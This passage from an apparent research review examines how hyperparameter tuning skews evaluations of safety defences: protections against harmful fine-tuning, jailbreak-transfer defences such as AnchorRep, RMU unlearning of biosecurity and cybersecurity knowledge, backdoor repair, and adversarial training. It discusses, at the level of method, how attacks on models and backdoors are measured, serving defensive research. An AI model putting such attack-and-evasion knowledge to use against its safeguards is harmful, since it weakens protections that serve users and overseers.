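The failure against the full-strength attack is harder to interpret. Hossain and colleagues never tuned a defence against that attack, so they showed only that configurations chosen for a weak attacker do not stop a strong one, and another configuration might do better. Even for the weakened attack, step 2 may not have found the best configuration. It minimises H(d, a₀), the harmfulness under one attack, but the defender wants to minimise W(d), the harmfulness under the worst attack. A configuration that came second in step 2 could therefore have come first in step 3.

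Using a fixed attack saves computation. If each new search in step 3 takes 40 attack runs, the procedure needs 150 runs per pairing, whereas a separate search for each of the 30 configurations would need 1,200.

### When only one method gets tuned

Most defence papers compare a new method with older ones, and the comparison can mislead if the researchers tune only their own. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) introduces a method for fine-tuning a model on a customer's data without losing safety. Many older methods limit the average loss of safety over a set of examples, which can hide a few severe failures, so this method instead limits the share of examples on which the model becomes noticeably less safe. It has three hyperparameters: how large a loss counts as noticeable, what share of examples may exceed it, and the slope of a function that makes the limit easier to train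 with.

They compared it with seven other defences, using hyperparameter values from the original papers wherever they could. In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table shows the share of Qwen3.5 4B's answers that were harmful after it was fine-tuned on these examples to classify film reviews.

| Defence | Harmful answers (%) | Accuracy on film reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
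| None | 54.6 | 97.3 |
| Vaccine | 68.8 | 96.3 |
| Booster | 66.5 | 94.3 |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3 | 95.2 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 34.0 | 95.7 |

Booster and Vaccine did worse than no defence. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that methods of this kind move harm around instead of controlling it when much of the data is harmful. Another possibility is that the inherited settings may not suit this model. On the larger Qwen3.5 9B, Booster did slightly better than no defence, with 62.8 per cent harmful answers compared with 67.0. The comparison also varies the amount of safety training along with the method. Following the original recipes, Entesari and Fazlyab gave Booster and Vaccine 20 epochs of safety training before the attack, while most of the other methods started from a model with only 3. They point out the same problem with Antibody, whose first stage changes both the loss and the number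 of epochs.

Entesari and Fazlyab don't seem to have gained much from their own tuning. Across the nine configurations they report on the film-review task, harmful answers ranged from 30.0 to 35.0 per cent, and they adopted one that scored 32.0 rather than the best. How much the other methods would have gained from tuning is less certain. On school mathematics, a rival called AsFT gave 34.8 per cent harmful answers and 13.8 per cent accuracy, while the new method gave 36.0 per cent harmful answers and 26.7 per cent accuracy. Entesari and Fazlyab regard AsFT's low harmfulness as a sign of a degraded model. But AsFT uses a penalty to restrain fine-tuning, and they tested only one strength. A weaker penalty might have improved accuracy while allowing a few more harmful answers.

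Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) made a more even comparison in *Pick your Poison*, which studies backdoors in image classifiers. An attacker puts a few altered images in the training data so that the classifier gives a label of the attacker's choice whenever a secret pattern appears. The defender can repair the classifier by training it further on a small set of trusted images. Lukas and Kerschbaum compared their own repair method with four others, and ran a separate grid search for every combination of dataset, model architecture and amount of trusted data.

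Their procedure also lets a defender tune without examples of the coming attack. The simulated defender uses the trusted images to plant a well-known type of backdoor, BadNets, in its own model. Because the defender knows the secret pattern, it can measure how well each configuration removes the backdoor. The search keeps the configuration with the lowest attack success rate among those that reduce ordinary accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Lukas and Kerschbaum then used that configuration against all six attacks in their test. The table gives averages over the six, calculated from their results with trusted data equal to 1 per cent of the training set.

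| Attacks that still succeed after repair (%) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and Kerschbaum's method | 1.8 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 25.7 | 22.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 47.8 | 33.0 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 70.5 | 36.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 67.8 | 57.7 |

Weight decay is a standard training technique that penalises large weights. With tuning, it beat all three of the specialised methods from earlier papers, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it almost matched Lukas and Kerschbaum's new repair method. If they had left out weight decay, or had run it at an arbitrary strength, their method would have appeared to lead by 12 percentage points on ImageNet instead of 2. Each figure comes from a single run, so even the order of the top two on ImageNet is uncertain. Thorough tuning also did not protect the new method from attackers who adapted to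 it. Two attacks that Lukas and Kerschbaum designed against it succeeded on both datasets, even when it had five times as much trusted data.

### The expected best score for a given budget

Researchers who tune every method equally must still decide how much tuning is enough. A defence that looks poor after 5 trials may look excellent after 50. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) therefore recommend reporting the score a team can expect after each number of trials.

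Their calculation assumes random search, in which the team draws each configuration independently from a fixed range. Let V be the score of one random configuration. The best of n scores is no higher than v only if all n of them are no higher than v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that they are all below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

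E[best of n] = Σᵥ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all possible scores. A team that has already run B configurations can estimate these probabilities from its own results, so the whole curve from n = 1 to n = B needs no further training. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had earlier used the same reasoning to define an expected best of n runs.

Dodge and colleagues showed that which method performs better can depend on the number of tuning trials. They tuned two classifiers to label the sentiment of sentences in five grades, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression, a simple method, had the higher expected accuracy with up to about 10 trials, and a neural network was better with more. A paper that reported only the best result from all 50 trials would lead a reader with time for five to choose the neural network, even though logistic regression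 has the higher expected accuracy at that number.

The formula is simplest when each configuration either works or doesn't. Suppose that one configuration in ten of some defence protects the model. If the trials are independent, the chance that 30 of them include at least one success is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If one configuration in ten works, 10 random trials have a 65 per cent chance of finding one. If only one in a hundred works, 30 trials succeed just 26 per cent of the time, and a team would need 299 for a 95 per cent chance. A failed search of 30 trials is therefore fairly strong evidence that fewer than a tenth of a defence's configurations work, but weak evidence that none do. RepNoise could easily be such a case. If six of the 630 configurations in its designers' grid worked, 30 random picks would miss all six about three times in four.

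In TAMPERBENCH, Booster's score of 0.41 on Llama 3 8B came from 30 trials over twelve hyperparameters, and even two values for each hyperparameter would make 4,096 combinations. A longer search might have found something better. We can't use the formula to estimate how much better, because Hossain and colleagues used the guided search program Optuna, so the trials are not independent. A guided search should need fewer trials if scores improve gradually towards the best settings, but it has little to guide it if only a few isolated configurations work. Readers can at least consider these possibilities, because Hossain and colleagues published the number of trials, the range of each hyperparameter and the score they used to choose the settings.

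Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found an error in how Dodge and colleagues estimate the curve. If a team sorts its B scores from worst to best, the 2019 method gives the score in position j the weight

(j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ

This amounts to drawing n scores from the list and putting each one back before the next draw. The same run can therefore come up twice, which wastes a draw, and the estimate is too low on average for every n above 1 (unless the scores never vary). The corrected version draws n different runs. It gives position j the weight

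C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. For example, suppose that a team tries five configurations of a defence, and that after an attack the models refuse 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 per cent of harmful requests.

| Number of trials (n) | 2019 estimate (%) | Corrected estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
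| 3 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 72.7 | 90.0 |

The gap is largest when n is close to the number of runs. Tang and colleagues ran simulations based on real tuning results. In one case, with 25 runs per method and budgets of 20 to 25 trials, the 2019 estimate on average ranked a simple neural network above a more complex one that was better. They also warn against calculating error bars with the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the same runs many times. With 50 runs and a budget of 20 trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 70 per cent of the time.

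The corrected estimate is unbiased but still noisy. In the example, the estimate for five trials is the team's best observed score, which came from a single lucky or skilful configuration. Another team's five trials might all score below 50.

The curve shows developers how the expected score depends on the number of tuning trials, so a developer who can run 3 trials may sensibly choose a different defence from one who can run 50. The left end of the curve is the average score over random configurations, and well-chosen default settings may do much better. A developer who won't tune at all therefore also needs the score at the default settings.

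The curve also depends on the range the team searches. If a defence's designers already know roughly which learning rate works and search only near it, their curve will rise faster than an outsider's would. The earlier trials they used to find that range are part of the tuning budget, but they do not appear in the graph.

### When more tuning makes the result worse

Extra trials can do harm as well as cost money. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, study what happens when a search picks a configuration that does well on the validation data (the examples used for choosing) but worse on new data than one it had preferred earlier. They define

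overtuning = test error of the final choice − lowest test error of any choice so far

Here a "choice" is any configuration that led on the validation data at some point in the search. To compare different tasks, they divide overtuning by the largest improvement that any of these choices made over the starting configuration:

relative overtuning = overtuning / (test error at the start − lowest test error of any choice so far)

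Suppose a team tunes a defence to reduce the share of attacks that succeed. The default configuration lets through 42 per cent of new attacks. The search finds a configuration that lets through 26 per cent, then switches to one that does better on the validation attacks but lets through 34 per cent of new ones. Overtuning is 34 − 26 = 8 percentage points. Relative overtuning is 8/(42 − 26) = 0.5, so the team has lost half of its gain. At 1 it would have lost the whole gain, and above 1 the final configuration would be worse than the default.

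With overtuning, the team deploys a worse configuration. In the earlier example, the reported score was too optimistic, but the team's choice did no harm because all 36 configurations were equally good.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies of general machine learning. They left out the roughly 38.5 per cent of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. Of the rest, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning, 70 per cent had relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10 per cent had it above 1. One study had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half of their runs. For most teams, then, the risk is a reason to check the final choice on fresh data and compare it with the default, not a reason to avoid tuning.

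None of these runs involved a defence against an attacker. One reason to expect more overtuning with such defences is that their scores can depend heavily on chance, as RepNoise's did on the random seed. A search that tries each configuration once could easily choose one because of a lucky seed, and a longer search has more chances to do so.

The other is that the validation attack and the real one may be of different kinds, whereas the definition of overtuning assumes that validation and test examples come from the same source. Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments give some idea of how much this can matter, because they tuned against BadNets and then tested five other attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent trusted data, fine-tuning with weight decay cut the success rate of BadNets from 100 to 13 per cent, but it cut the rate of an attack with adversarially crafted patterns only from 98 to 64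 per cent, and that of one that blends a faint pattern into the whole image from 94 to 45 per cent. Those two attacks may be harder to remove whatever the tuning, as Lukas and Kerschbaum didn't report whether another strength of weight decay would have worked better against them. But a developer who had seen only the BadNets result would have greatly overestimated the protection against both.

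## Does one configuration carry over to other models and datasets?

Tuning takes the most work when a team has to repeat it for every model it releases. If a configuration that suited one model also suited the next, the team could tune once and reuse the result. Booster's uneven gains from tuning are a reason not to assume that configurations carry over, but they come from one defence on three models. There is more evidence on the unlearning method RMU, because several teams have tuned it independently on different models.

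### RMU's loss and its steering coefficient

RMU is the successor to CUT, the method behind the running example. It pushes the activations on hazardous texts towards an arbitrary target:

loss = ‖new activations on hazardous text − c × u‖² + α × ‖new activations on ordinary text − old activations on ordinary text‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector (a list of numbers treated as an arrow), and u is a random direction of length 1 that the team draws once and keeps fixed. The target therefore has length c, called the steering coefficient. The retain weight α and the window of three updated layers work as they do in CUT. If training succeeds, every hazardous question produces nearly the same meaningless activations, so the later layers receive little information they can use to produce an answer.

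A value of c can work at one layer and fail at another. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, kept c at 6.5 on Zephyr 7B and varied the target layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but did poorly at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activations on hazardous texts were shorter than 6.5, and training stretched them towards the target. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length stayed the same during training, and the forget loss never converged. A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so the three layers being trained can lengthen the total more easily than they can cancel what earlier layers have added.

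The researchers also measured how strongly a disturbance at one layer affects the layers after it:

noise sensitivity = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

Here h is the average activation on hazardous texts, ξ is the disturbance and g is the computation in the layers that follow. In Zephyr, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, sensitivity fell with depth, so a disturbance that scrambles the answer when applied at an early layer has less effect at a later one. This is another reason to use a larger c at later layers. A developer can't work out from either finding which c to use on a new model.

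Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the length of the target relative to the old activations:

target = β × ‖old activations on the hazardous text‖ × u

With β = 5, an activation of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and an activation of length 20 gets a target of length 100. On Zephyr, scaling the target this way lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions by a further 13.1 percentage points on average at layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6 points at layers 11 to 31. The developer no longer has to search for c at every layer. But Dang and colleagues acknowledge that β is also a setting, which they chose by grid search from 2, 3, 5 and 10.

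### One configuration on four models, and then on other data

Adaptive RMU also provides some of the best evidence that a configuration can carry over. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after unlearning. All the runs used β = 5, a retain weight of 1,200, layer 7 as the target, and the same learning rate and number of steps.

| Model | Biosecurity questions (%) | Cybersecurity questions (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
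|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 23.7 | 43.5 → 26.5 | 58.1 → 55.0 |
| Yi 6B | 64.8 → 26.1 | 41.1 → 25.5 | 60.0 → 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2 → 29.3 | 43.9 → 26.8 | 62.0 → 60.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3 → 26.3 | 44.1 → 26.3 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

On all four models, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to within five points of guessing, and general knowledge fell by no more than 3.5 points. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, so the four models are less varied than they look.

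The result also depends on having picked layer 7. At layer 8, the same settings left Yi's biosecurity accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.3 per cent. They removed the hazardous knowledge from Mistral but lowered its general-knowledge score by 11 points, and they worked fairly well on Llama. A developer who had used layer 8 for every model would have concluded that the configuration does not carry over.

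The same settings did much worse when the data changed. Dang and colleagues tried to make Zephyr unlearn economics, law and physics, using the corresponding parts of MMLU. At layer 7, accuracy in all three fell close to chance, but accuracy in the other subjects dropped from 58.9 to 39.4 per cent. At every layer where accuracy in all three fell below 30 per cent, accuracy in the other subjects dropped by at least 13 points.

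In another test, the researchers kept the hazardous texts but replaced Wikitext, the source of ordinary texts, with harmless biology papers and harmless code. Biosecurity accuracy then stayed at 62.6 per cent when they applied the method at layer 7. Applying it at layers 6 and 10 removed the knowledge but also cut MMLU accuracy to about 30 per cent. The researchers attributed this to shared vocabulary, which makes the hazardous and harmless texts harder to separate. They did not try other values of α or β on the new data, so it is unclear whether the method failed or only this configuration, but a developer who reused the configuration would have had the same bad result.

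### What other teams chose for RMU

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tuned RMU on Llama 3 8B and found the method "quite sensitive to hyperparameter choice". Most combinations either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its general ability. Their search covered five retain weights from 1 to 10,000, target layers between 3 and 17, and five training lengths from 100 to 300 batches. They do not report how many combinations failed in each way.

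They appear to have left c at the default in RMU's released code throughout the search. If so, we would expect failures at the later layers, given the work on activation length, and matching c to each layer might have avoided some of them. Their finding is good evidence that RMU is hard to tune in its original form, but weaker evidence about the adaptive version.

Even a compressed copy of the same model may need different settings. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied RMU and GPTQ, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, in both orders. Unlearning worked worse when they compressed the model first, and accuracy on the hazardous questions differed by 18 percentage points between the two orders. With AWQ, another compression method, the difference was 1 point.

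Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) tuned RMU more thoroughly in *CRISP*, where they compared it with their own unlearning method. They ran a guided search over 200 configurations per method and chose separate settings for each of the four pairings of two models with two topics. The table compares their RMU settings with those of the other teams. Their paper calls α "intervention strength", but it is presumably the retain weight.

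| Team | Model | Topic | Target layer | c | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Both | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Kolbeinsson and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Both | 3 | Default | 1,000 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Biosecurity | 7 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Cybersecurity | 7 | 100 | 50 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Biosecurity | 7 | 30 | 5 |
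| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Cybersecurity | 7 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the four searches by Ashuach and colleagues, the chosen retain weight varies 200-fold and the chosen steering coefficient, c, varies 33-fold. Differences in activation length between models could explain some of the variation in c. They probably can't explain why the best c for Gemma was ten times larger for biosecurity than for cybersecurity, since the same layers were edited for both.

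A shared value might still do well even though the best values differ. If c = 100 and c = 1,000 give almost the same score, which one scores higher is down to chance. The paper reports only the four best values, so readers can't calculate RMU's hyperparameter sensitivity from it.

Ashuach and colleagues see signs of robustness. When they plotted every configuration for the cybersecurity topic, the results for RMU clustered tightly near the ideal point, where the model scores no better than chance on hazardous questions and keeps its harmless knowledge of computing. Two things weaken this evidence. A guided search runs most of its trials near settings that have already scored well, so some clustering would appear even if most of the range were useless. And Gemma answered only 33.9 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly before unlearning, so a configuration that did nothing would score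 within nine points of the ideal on those questions.

Their own method, CRISP, seems to need less adjustment. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features that are more active on hazardous texts, and then trains the model to suppress them. The search selected the same learning rate, 0.00004, in all four cases, from a range of 0.00001 to 0.0001. The suppression strength varied only between 20 and 40, but this is weaker evidence, because the search allowed only values from 10 to 50, whereas RMU's steering coefficient could range from 2 to 1,000.

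### Learning the retain weight during training

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau reported in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (May 2026) that the best retain weight varied substantially across models and datasets. They proposed a version of RMU that adjusts this weight, α, during training, and they write that this removes the need for extensive manual tuning.

They made two changes, and one of them does eliminate a hyperparameter. Their forget loss measures only the angle between the activations and the target:

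forget loss = 1 − cosine(new activations, c × u)

The cosine of the angle between two arrows does not depend on their lengths, so any positive c gives the same loss. The paper's formula includes c, but a developer could delete it.

The second change replaces a fixed α with one that the program updates using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries slightly different values and moves towards those with better results. According to the paper, a better result is a lower total loss. But α multiplies the retain loss, which is never negative, so for any given state of the model, the easiest way to lower the total is to lower α, which puts less weight on preserving ordinary knowledge. Something else has to keep α from falling too far, such as its starting value, how fast it changes or how long training lasts. Atil and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.01 for α but no starting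 value. In their experiments on unlearning toxic language, α ended at 43 on Llama 3.1 8B, 78 on Mistral 7B, 5.7 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 on Olmo 3 7B. These figures may reflect what each model needed, or partly how far α had drifted when training stopped.

So the method replaces the choice of α with choices about how to learn it. This would still be progress if the same choices worked on every model. Atil and colleagues measure success by multiplying a safety score by a utility score, both corrected for guessing. On hazardous knowledge, their method raised the product from 0.28 to 0.43 on Mistral, from 0.27 to 0.35 on Olmo and from 0.30 to 0.33 on Qwen. On Llama, the product fell from 0.29 to 0.00. A product of zero means that the model's general knowledge is no better than guessing, so on one of the four models the automatic adjustment did not prevent the kind of damage the retain loss is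 meant to prevent.

Adaptive RMU did no better in the same comparison, scoring 0.00 on Mistral 7B. The result that Dang and colleagues reported for that model would score about 0.40 by the same formula. The two teams may have used different releases of Mistral or different settings. Atil and colleagues do not list the β or target layer they used for Adaptive RMU, so readers can't tell whether they ran the original configuration and it failed to carry over, or ran a different one.

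### Universal defaults and per-model values in AnchorRep

Some papers divide their settings into those that stay the same and those that change. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, September 2026) does this for a defence against jailbreaks that attackers develop on one public model and then use on another. Such attacks work better between models of the same family when their activations have a similar structure. The defence therefore trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts stop resembling those of a second, frozen model, the anchor.

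The loss has five weighted terms. The repulsion term pushes the two models' activations apart. The refusal term moves activations on harmful prompts in a direction associated with refusing. The coherence term keeps activations close to their old values, the output term keeps the answers to harmless prompts the same, and an optional text term trains the model on written refusals. On five models from four families, the defence cut the success rate of borrowed attacks to 1.1 per cent or less, compared with 36 per cent on Mistral 7B before the defence.

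Wertheizer and colleagues list several "universal defaults", including a coherence weight of 1, a LoRA rank of 32 and a target layer halfway through the model. The refusal weight is 0.15 for every model in their table of final settings, but 0.1 for Llama 3 in the text. The other settings varied as follows.

| Defended model | Anchor | Repulsion weight | Output weight | Text weight | Learning rate | Steps |
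|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00005 | 200 |
| Mistral 7B | Qwen1.5 7B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.000075 | 600 |
| Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 7B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 200 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.00002 | 200 |
| Phi-3 14B | Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 200 |

The paper lists the learning rate as a universal default, but the values in its table differ by a factor of ten. It says that only the repulsion weight is strongly model-sensitive and that the output and text weights vary within narrow ranges. Its experiments on Mistral suggest that even these ranges are too wide. The researchers tried four alternative values for each of the five weights, changing one weight at a time, and all 20 runs broke at least one of their limits on lost utility. With the chosen configuration, Mistral refused about 4 percentage points more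 of the harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts than without the defence. Halving or doubling any single weight raised that increase to between 14 and 63 points.

Some of the alternatives happen to be values that the same paper uses on other models. With Llama's output weight of 0.4, Mistral refused 56 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. With Vicuna's text weight of 0.08, it refused 37 points more, and with Llama's text weight of 0, it gave garbled answers to 18 per cent of them. These runs come close to a direct test of whether individual settings carry over between models, and none of the three did.

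The attack success rate, by contrast, never exceeded 6 per cent in the 20 runs. Someone who looked only at safety would conclude that AnchorRep hardly depends on its settings. The researchers also retrained each defence on four different sets of harmful prompts, and attack success stayed at or below 5 per cent. This check has the same problem, because they do not report how many harmless prompts the retrained models refused.

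Two rows of the sweep, for refusal weights of 0.04 and 0.30, are identical in every column, so one may be a copying error. The results also jump up and down as the weights rise, which suggests that chance differences between training runs may be large. If so, a second run of the chosen configuration might break the limits too.

The universal settings are better evidence for reuse, but they need careful interpretation. The refusal weight is 0.15 in all five rows of the table, yet halving it on Mistral raised refusals by 57 points. A weight can stay constant across models because the researchers adjusted the other weights around it. The halfway layer has stronger support. Wertheizer and colleagues tried several depths on all five models, and only the middle one gave both near-zero attack success and no garbled answers on every model. Like β in Adaptive RMU, it is a relative setting, so the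 layer it picks depends on how many layers the model has.

### A relative setting that failed: fast adversarial training

Relative settings can fail too. Ordinary adversarial training of image classifiers is slow because it attacks every training image in several small steps, and each step needs a pass through the network. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that one large step from a random starting point could be enough. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), a step of 10 gave 46 per cent accuracy on attacked images, close to what much slower methods achieved. With a step of 16, that accuracy was 0 per cent.

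Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, often within a single pass through the data, the network learns to resist the one-step attack it trains against and loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images stays high (86 per cent in the run with a step of 16), so a team that doesn't try a stronger attack may not notice the collapse.

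A step 1.25 times the limit, such as 10 at a limit of 8, does not work at every limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that at a limit of 16 this ratio produced networks with 0 per cent accuracy on attacked images. A one-step attack treats the network as a straight-line function over the whole range of allowed changes, and this approximation can become inaccurate as the range grows. The random start had helped mainly by reducing the average change to each image.

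They prevented the collapse with GradAlign, an extra term in the loss that keeps the network's gradients pointing in similar directions throughout the allowed range. It raised accuracy on attacked images at the limit of 16 to about 29 per cent. But the term has its own weight, which they increased tenfold, from 0.2 at a limit of 8 to 2.0 at a limit of 16. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, later matched GradAlign with about a third of the computation by adding more random noise before the step and no longer trimming the result back to the limit. Their method still requires choosing how much noise to add.

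### Freezing the configuration before the test

In most of the experiments with modern language models described here, the researchers could see results on a model before they settled its configuration. In a more convincing test, a team would develop its defence on some models and datasets, publish one complete configuration, and then apply it unchanged to model families and topics it had not used in development. If the defence uses a rule, such as a target five times as long as the old activations, the team would keep the rule the same and let it produce different numbers on different models. The rule could use anything a developer has before release, including the model's activations, but not the results of the attacks in the test.

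The team would also tune the defence separately on each new model, with a stated budget, and report

shortfall = score with separate tuning − score with the frozen configuration

This is the comparison used to measure hyperparameter sensitivity, applied to models that were not used to choose the shared configuration. The tuned runs take a lot of compute, but they help to distinguish a configuration that failed to carry over from a defence that is weak at any setting. Without them, either could explain why the method with a learned α scored zero on Llama.

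AnchorRep shows that a configuration reused on another model or dataset may reduce only safety or only utility, so the test needs a separate limit for each. It would also need a separate search for attacks on each defended model.

A handful of successes would support only a modest claim. Suppose that a frozen configuration works on all n of the new models, and that they are a random sample of the models developers might use. With 95 per cent confidence, the share of such models on which it fails is at most

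1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four models the limit is 53 per cent, and for ten it is 26 per cent. A team would need 59 successes in a row to bring it down to 5 per cent. The four-model result for Adaptive RMU is even weaker evidence than the formula implies, because two of the models are closely related and the researchers had searched for β. With so few models, researchers can report which model families a configuration worked on, but they can't establish that it works everywhere.

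## What the count leaves out: training settings and the data used for selection

A defence's results can depend on unlisted choices even when its list of hyperparameters is short. Some are inherited training settings, such as weight decay. Others concern how the team picked its configuration. Even a team that tuned only one hyperparameter may have picked its value using attacks or labels that a developer would not have.

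### Weight decay in adversarial training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of variants of adversarial training for image classifiers, each supposedly better than the original. Benchmarks then showed that the original did about as well as nearly all of them if researchers stopped training early. To find out why, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the training settings of 21 published versions, all for CIFAR-10, and found little consistency. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Nine versions used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001.

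They then ran plain adversarial training themselves, mostly changing one setting at a time. They limited the change to each pixel to 8 throughout. They tested each network with PGD-10, which alters an image in ten small steps, and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. The table shows the effect of weight decay on one large network.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Under PGD-10 (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
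|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| 0.0002 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| 0.0005 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |

Accuracy under PGD-10 rises by more than 7 percentage points between the lowest and highest weight decay. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changes, so a team that looked only at those images would have had no reason to prefer a weight decay of 0.0005.

A gap that large can reverse the ranking of two methods. The paper introducing TRADES, a popular variant, used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the study that reported such good results for early stopping used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues trained both methods at both values.

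| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| TRADES | 50.9 | 53.8 |

TRADES beats plain adversarial training by about two points when both use the same weight decay, at either value. But if each method keeps the weight decay from its own paper, plain adversarial training wins by 1.3 points. These results have no error bars, so differences this small are uncertain. Still, changing the weight decay changed each method's result by about three points, more than switching methods did.

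Some changes to a setting look harmful only because another setting was not changed to match. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.6 to 50.2 per cent, but raising the learning rate by the same factor brought it back to 55.5 per cent. Other choices, such as increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training, made little difference.

Pang and colleagues proposed a common baseline for CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a network with residual connections (shortcuts that let a layer's input skip past it). They also recommended that the network's normalisation layers use their stored averages, not the current batch's, while attacks are generated for training. Slightly softened training labels and a smooth activation function may help too.

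A common baseline makes comparisons fairer, but it may suit some methods more than others. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added only 1.1 points under AutoAttack for the fast one-step method discussed earlier and 1.4 for FreeAT, another variant that needs little compute. Pang and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold on other datasets. A common baseline also doesn't remove the effect of the random seed, which alone determined whether RepNoise worked.

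### Opposite settings for two kinds of attack

Ordinary training settings can change a model's robustness even when it has no added defence. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained image classifiers without adversarial examples and varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size. They then tested two kinds of attack that don't require access to the model's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses other models, called surrogates, to make altered images that may also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different images, up to 500 in this study, and watches how its scores change.

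The table gives results for a single network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Only the learning rate differs between rows.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Under transfer attack (%) | Under query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84 | 49 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |

Zimmer and Karame explain the conflict through smoothness, which is how gradually the model's loss changes as the image changes. A low learning rate tends to produce a less smooth model, whose gradients point in different directions from those of the surrogates, so images built to fool the surrogates often fail against it. But for each image, there also tends to be some small change that makes a less smooth model answer wrongly, and an attacker who can query the model directly has a better chance of finding it. Weight decay and batch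 size showed similar conflicts, while momentum had little effect on a single network.

A researcher could easily mistake such an effect for the benefit of a new defence. Suppose a team adds a term to the loss, lowers the learning rate to keep training stable, and tests only transfer attacks. The model might resist half the attacks, up from none, even if the new term does nothing. The team could truthfully report that its method adds one hyperparameter.

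The conflict is partial. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 configurations for a compromise, scoring each on its accuracy on unaltered images and under whichever attack did more damage. The best configuration for a single network kept 87 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, 51 per cent under the transfer attack and 30 per cent under the query attack. Adversarial training was 18 percentage points more accurate under the transfer attack and 38 points more accurate under the query attack, but it takes far more computation.

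This configuration may also have succeeded partly because the surrogates all used default settings. An attacker who guessed that the target had an unusually low learning rate could train surrogates the same way, and the transferred images might then fool the target more often. On ImageNet, where the researchers varied only the learning rate, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11 to 20 per cent but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 69 to 47 per cent.

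### Worst-group accuracy and Just Train Twice

Anyone training an image classifier can run PGD-10 on it, so a developer could choose weight decay the same way. But methods that train for the worst-off group often depend on information that is harder to get.

Researchers usually define a group by a class together with some other attribute. *NeuronTune* (2025), which concerns training without any group labels, gives the standard measure:

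worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy on any one group

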